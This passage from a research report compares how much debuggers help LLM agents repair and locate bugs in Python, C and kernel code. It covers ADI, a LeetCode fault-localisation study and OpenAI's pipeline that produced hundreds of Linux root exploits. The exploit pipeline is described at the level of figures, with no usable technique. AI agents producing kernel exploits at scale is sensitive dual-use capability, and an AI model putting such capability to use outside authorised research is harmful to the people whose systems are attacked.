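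The researchers tested the agent on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, adding one part of the record at a time. The agent fixed 130 issues without ADI, 142 with the line-by-line trace, 145 with arguments added, and 152 with return values added as well. The last two increases are small enough to be chance, but the trace seems to account for at least half of the total gain.

ADI also helped two existing agents, mini-SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover. They fixed 12 to 28 more of the 500 issues, a gain of 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points, at an extra cost of 7 to 18 cents per issue. The reported gains of 6.2% to 18.5% are again relative.

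### Which design has the best evidence?

ADI has the most convincing evidence that the interface itself matters, because the researchers tested otherwise similar agents with ADI, plain pdb and no debugger. InspectCoder's experiment also includes plain pdb, but its figures conflict, which makes the result hard to use. Debug2Fix has the largest gains on realistic bugs, but its best setup combines a debugger, a second agent and a compulsory investigation.

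InspectCoder's performance collapsed with plain pdb, which seems to contradict the ADI study, where plain pdb did little harm apart from the cost. The difference may be that ADI's agent could return to its shell when debugging failed, as it did with the Astropy bug, while InspectCoder's debugging agent had no shell. Magnuson and colleagues' main results fit this explanation, since pdb did no harm alongside a shell but was a poor replacement for one.

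Some of the reported gains may also be due to chance differences between runs. InspectCoder fixed 33 bugs that none of four competing systems fixed, but Magnuson and colleagues point out that each system ran only once. The standard deviations in their own main study were at most 1.4 points. ADI's gain of 8.8 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its gain of 2.2 points with Qwen3 might not be repeatable.

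The costs of the three designs are harder to compare. InspectCoder spent two cents per bug to repair a single known function, while ADI's agent had to search whole projects. Garg and Huang report tokens instead of dollars.

### What would carry over to C?

InspectWare's checks should carry over to GDB fairly well, because GDB also has commands that work only when the program is in the right state. K-REPRO already has a similar safeguard for a paused kernel. Wang and colleagues say GDB could support their approach, but they haven't tried it.

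Testing a fix while the program is paused would be riskier in C than in Python. If the trial code fails in Python, it usually raises an exception, and InspectWare keeps the session open. The same mistake in C could overwrite more memory or crash the program, and the agent would have to start again.

Debug2Fix's questions and answers would work in any programming language, but the command that starts a debugging session would need a C version. Build failures were a common problem in Java, and C projects use many build systems. SEC-bench's ready-made build scripts would avoid some of this trouble. Garg and Huang list C and C++ among the languages they haven't tried.

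ADI would need the most changes. Its record shows how each line changes the program's variables, which is usually enough in Python. In C, a line can change memory that belongs to a variable it doesn't name. In the toy program from the first section, a record of only the variables named in `clear_readings` would show `i` rising to 10 and a write to `readings[10]`, but not that `count` had become zero. A watchpoint on `count` would show that change.

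Shortened loops could also hide the cause of a bug. ADI would keep the toy program's bad write, which happens on the last pass, but would drop one in the middle of a long loop. The ADI researchers expect the current design to work less well on memory leaks, concurrency bugs and bugs that involve many short function calls. The last group can include use-after-free bugs, which can be hard to follow because different functions may allocate the memory, free it and use it again.

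Two of the repair agents described earlier, VulDebugger from Liu and colleagues and DebugHarness from Sun and colleagues, adapt a C debugger for the model. Besides its condensing scripts, DebugHarness has a layer that checks the model's commands before running them. Neither team compared its interface with plain GDB or LLDB. Sun and colleagues' ablation removed debuggers but kept the software around them, so even the "GDB-only" version was easier to use than GDB in a shell.

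None of these studies tested one model on the same memory-safety bugs with no debugger, with plain GDB and with a GDB interface designed for agents. It's therefore unknown whether ADI's advantage over pdb would hold for GDB, or whether a debugging agent would help with a corrupted heap as much as it did with Java exceptions.

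## Do stronger models still need a debugger?

Stronger models hardly need a debugger for short Python programs. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues tested three recent models on programs with one planted bug each, and all three found nearly every bug just by reading the code. Security work involves far longer programs and bugs that corrupt memory, so the result may not apply there. OpenAI and Google have used recent models to find many real vulnerabilities, but their results don't show whether a debugger helped.

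### Finding one wrong line

Most of the experiments described so far counted repairs, which mixes the skill of finding a fault with the skill of fixing it. An agent can find the right line and then write a bad patch, or pass the tests with a patch in the wrong place. Daxerer and colleagues asked the agent only to name the faulty line and explain the fault.

They took 150 exercises from the programming site LeetCode, each with a description, a correct Python solution and a set of tests. They planted one-line faults in the solutions, such as a number changed by one or the wrong operator or variable. This gave them 610 faulty versions of 144 solutions. The solutions were short, with a median length of 8 lines for the easy exercises and 19 for the hard ones.

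One exercise asks for the best profit from buying a share and selling it later. The solution goes through a list of prices, keeping the lowest price so far in `mi` and the best profit in `ans`. With the planted fault, the central line reads:

```python
ans = max(ans, v + mi)    # should be v - mi
```

Here `v` is the current price. Anyone who knows that profit is the selling price minus the buying price can see the mistake without calculating anything.

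The exercises are public, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. To make the programs less familiar, the researchers rewrote each one in five ways that didn't change what it did. One rewrite replaced the variable names with single letters, and another added distracting comments and code that never runs. The others disguised constants and split up expressions, restructured loops and conditions, or combined many of these changes. The researchers kept a rewritten program only if it failed the same test as the original and undoing the planted bug fixed it, which left 3,022 programs.

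The models were OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, a much smaller model with downloadable weights that the researchers ran themselves. Each model tried every program twice in each of three conditions. With no tools, it saw only the description and the code. With optional tools, it could also run its own Python scripts, or run them in a debugger with breakpoints, stepping and commands for inspecting values. In the "encouraged" condition, it had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence from them before answering. The agents never saw the tests. These are the shares of faults that they located:

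| Model | Programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna 6 | Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Luna 6 | Rewritten | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Original | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Rewritten | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | Original | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Sol 6.1 | Rewritten | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Encouraging tool use raised Luna's score on the rewritten programs by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.3, removing more than 60% of each model's remaining errors. Sol had almost no errors to remove, so the test can't show whether tools would help it with harder programs.

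The scores depend slightly on how the answers were marked. Some rewrites split the faulty statement over several lines, and the researchers accepted any of those lines. If they had accepted only the exact line with the planted change, Luna's score on the rewritten programs without tools would have been 89.4%. The looser rule seems fair, because the researchers checked 135 of the answers that only this rule accepted, and the explanation was right in 133.

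### What running the program added

New variable names and distracting comments hardly affected the scores. Most of the drop came from rewrites that restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, turning `x > 0` into "not not `x > 0`". On these programs, Luna and Qwen failed to locate many faults they had located in the original versions. In about 70% of these failures, they blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

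The mistake is understandable, because some of the planted faults did consist of an added or missing "not", and the agent had been told that the program contained exactly one fault. Running the program shows that the condition works as intended, so that line is not the fault. When encouraged to use the tools, Luna made almost four-fifths fewer errors on these two kinds of rewrite.

A script can provide that evidence as well as a debugger can. When the tools were optional, the agents hardly ever chose the debugger:

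| Model (rewritten programs) | Debugger used, optional | Only scripts used, optional | Debugger used, encouraged | Average tokens: none / optional / encouraged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna 6 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 100.0% | 2,000 / 3,300 / 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 6.2% | 93.6% | 41.7% | 5,000 / 38,300 / 73,500 |
| Sol 6.1 | 0.2% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 1,700 / 4,900 / 32,200 |

Sol and Qwen nearly always ran a script instead, while Luna usually answered without running anything. Sol ran scripts in 98.4% of its attempts even though it could find 99.9% of the faults by reading. An agent's choice to use a tool is therefore poor evidence that it needs the tool.

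Qwen benefited as much when the tools were optional as when it was encouraged to use them. Encouragement added another 0.6 points for Luna, but the debugger may not explain that gain, because Luna also ran about six times as many scripts when encouraged and took more turns before answering. Daxerer and colleagues didn't test scripts without a debugger, and they recommend doing so in future work.

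About half of Luna's 1.5-point gain from optional tools came from attempts in which it used no tool. The tool descriptions in its instructions may have made it read more carefully, or the result may be partly chance. The researchers warn against concluding much from this split, because the agent decides whether to use a tool after seeing how difficult the program looks.

Models encouraged to use tools took 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens as models that only read the code, but the price rose only three- to fivefold because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. At list prices, 1,000 attempts with Luna on the rewritten programs cost $1.60 with encouragement and $0.32 without tools. The extra $1.28 produced about 21 more correct answers, at roughly six cents each. For Qwen, each additional correct answer cost about $1.40. Even $1.40 would be a trivial price for finding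 a serious vulnerability, though tracing one would take far longer.

Using a stronger model improved accuracy more than adding tools did. Sol without tools was more accurate than Luna or Qwen when they were encouraged to use tools. It also answered in about five seconds, compared with 47 for Luna and 350 for Qwen. However, Luna with tools cost less than half as much as Sol.

### Why reading may now be enough

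Daxerer and colleagues suggest that models no longer need to run such programs because they have become much better at predicting what code will do. They cite results on CruxEval, whose functions are 3 to 13 lines long. Earlier models predicted 46% to 81% of the outputs correctly, while recent reasoning models get 93% to 98% right from the source code alone.

This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Finding a fault doesn't always require predicting what the program will do, as the share-price example shows. A model might also recognise the exercise from its description, which the rewriting left unchanged, and compare the code with a solution it remembers. The errors with double negatives suggest that Luna and Qwen sometimes picked a line because it looked odd, without working out what it did.

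Earlier results are consistent with the idea that stronger models benefit less. In a master's thesis that Daxerer and colleagues cite, Daxerer had models repair deliberately confusing LeetCode programs. Optional scripts and debugging raised Qwen 3.6's success rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. The thesis used just 16 exercises, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the models.

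debug-gym seemed to show the opposite in 2025, when the more capable models gained from pdb and the weaker ones did worse with it. Both results make sense if a model has to be fairly capable before it can use a debugger well, but gets little from one when it can already solve the problem by reading. On that view, the benefit depends on how hard the bug is for the particular model. Sol might gain nothing from a debugger on a 19-line exercise and a good deal on a browser engine.

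### How far this applies to security

Security bugs differ from these exercises in several ways, first in the amount of code involved. A typical CyberGym project is tens of thousands of times longer than these solutions, so an agent has to choose what to read, and a bug may depend on code in several files. Small prediction errors also add up over a long program run, as they would for the model that Beck and colleagues trained to imitate a debugger.

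Some evidence suggests that length matters even in Python. Daxerer and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues in which the researchers rewrote programs averaging 250 lines, and models then missed 78% of the faults they had previously located. Most of the models were also older, so length may explain only part of the difference.

The exercises also came with a precise description of what the program should do, and the agents knew that there was exactly one fault. Someone auditing a kernel doesn't have that assurance. A repair agent, however, usually starts with a PoC and a sanitizer report, and the LeetCode test had no equivalent of either.

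In C, the source doesn't fully determine what a faulty program will do. A strong model would easily spot the `<=` in the toy program, but it could not tell from the source alone that the mistake would overwrite `count`. Fixing the bug doesn't require knowing this, but judging its severity often does. A debugger is therefore more likely to remain useful for assessing exploitability than for finding a mistake that is visible in the code.

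Programs without source code may be another exception. Running the code helped most on the awkward rewrites, and decompiled code and obfuscated malware look more like those rewrites than like ordinary source.

Still, models can find some memory-safety bugs by reading alone. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes a vulnerability that OpenAI's o3 found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code without any tools. The code freed a record of the logged-in user, but the program could still use that record afterward without replacing it. To find the bug, the model had to consider what several paths through the code would do, which is close to the skill that CruxEval measures. One success doesn't show how many similar bugs the model would miss.

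Recent results in both repair and reproduction suggest that stronger models gain little from a debugger. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed nearly all of the SEC-bench repair tasks in Shen and colleagues' tests, leaving little room for a debugger to improve the pass rate, and K-REPRO did about as well without GDB as with it. But a passing patch may still be wrong, and the Codex agent may have been able to start GDB from its shell.

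### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest recent demonstration comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026. In a single run in October, a pipeline of agents using an unreleased cybersecurity model validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each vulnerability could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

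The pipeline began with agents reading code. Antipov (2026) reports in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* that agents selected 5,034 areas of the kernel, covering 2.8 million lines or about 7% of the code, and found 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours. In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) calls the agents that chose the areas "scouts" and the ones that examined them "analysts".

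Other agents then tried to show that the bugs were real. They wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines with memory-error detectors, which serve the same purpose as the sanitizers in the earlier experiments. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of the suspected bugs, or 74.7%. Antipov says the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the other 584, so some may also be real.

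The agents next tested what an attacker could gain from each confirmed bug on an ordinary Linux distribution with its standard defences enabled. They produced 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct vulnerabilities after OpenAI merged the duplicates.

So the pipeline relied heavily on running the kernel, and with a model that only read code, OpenAI would have had 2,308 unconfirmed suspicions. It is less clear whether the agents also used a debugger. Neither Antipov nor Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) mentions one, but short news reports often leave out such details. An agent that controls a virtual machine may be able to connect GDB to the kernel inside it, as K-REPRO's agents did. Without a second run in which the agents couldn't use a debugger, we can't infer its effect from the total of 948.

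The run does show that a recent model can exploit kernel bugs on a large scale. ExploitGym had found kernel bugs the hardest for the two leading agents, and gave the difficulty of debugging a kernel as one reason. OpenAI's agents either overcame that difficulty or found enough bugs for which it didn't matter. The two success rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's agents chose from bugs they had found themselves, while ExploitGym gave its agents a fixed list.

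In an earlier run in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities of the same kind for $513,690, according to Radar Digital. That is about $3,100 each, compared with $1,279 in October. The October run cost 2.4 times as much but found 5.7 times as many vulnerabilities, even though Linux developers had spent three more months fixing bugs. The stronger model probably explains much of the difference, but OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline between the runs.

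A test can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 20 of 200 successful attacks from an early run, the agent gained control through a different vulnerability from the one it was supposed to test. OpenAI then tightened its checks. The outcome alone looks the same in both cases, so evidence about which code ran, from a debugger or otherwise, could help catch this kind of mistake.

The patches are harder to assess than the bugs. People at OpenAI reviewed the agents' findings and patches before sending them to the Linux developers. By the end of the ten-day study, 61 vulnerabilities had been fixed in the main version of the kernel, and another 43 had patches in preparation. Those figures include fixes that Linux developers made independently. Most of the 948 generated patches had therefore not yet been through the developers' review, which tests a patch much better than checking whether it stops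 an attack.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published evidence on AI and vulnerability research, found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help, and that patching was the least measured of these tasks. The survey rates systems by how much work they leave to people and how often their results are correct. These ratings can show that agents have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools.

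### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the bugs that an AI agent and a fuzzer each found in Chrome's V8 engine between April and September 2026. It comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, reviews changes to the code once a day and writes a PoC for any bug it finds. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, continually generates JavaScript programs and runs them to see what breaks.

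The result depends on what one counts:

| Reports from April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---:|---:|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Bugs labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates. Groß calls 45 against 37 roughly a tie. He doesn't compare cost per bug, because Google hasn't tuned either system for cost.

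Both systems send their bugs to ClusterFuzz, a Google service that sorts crashes automatically. It partly relies on the call stack to recognise duplicates. In one case, it treated two reports as separate because their call stacks differed slightly, although they were probably of the same bug. A person with a debugger might have connected them, but the service automatically closed the second report once a fix for the first had stopped the crash.

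The evidence from running V8 thus consists mainly of PoCs and crash reports. Groß doesn't mention a debugger when describing how Big Sleep works in production. That is weak evidence that it lacks one, because Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, an earlier Google project that gave its model a debugger. Even if Big Sleep has no debugger, the comparison is between two whole systems, so it couldn't isolate the debugger's effect.

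Reading code hasn't replaced running it. Only about 25% of the bugs in the six-month sample were found by both systems. This probably understates how many both could find, because a bug that one system reports may be fixed before the other reaches it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at roughly 60%. Even at that rate, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems, and Groß recommends using both.
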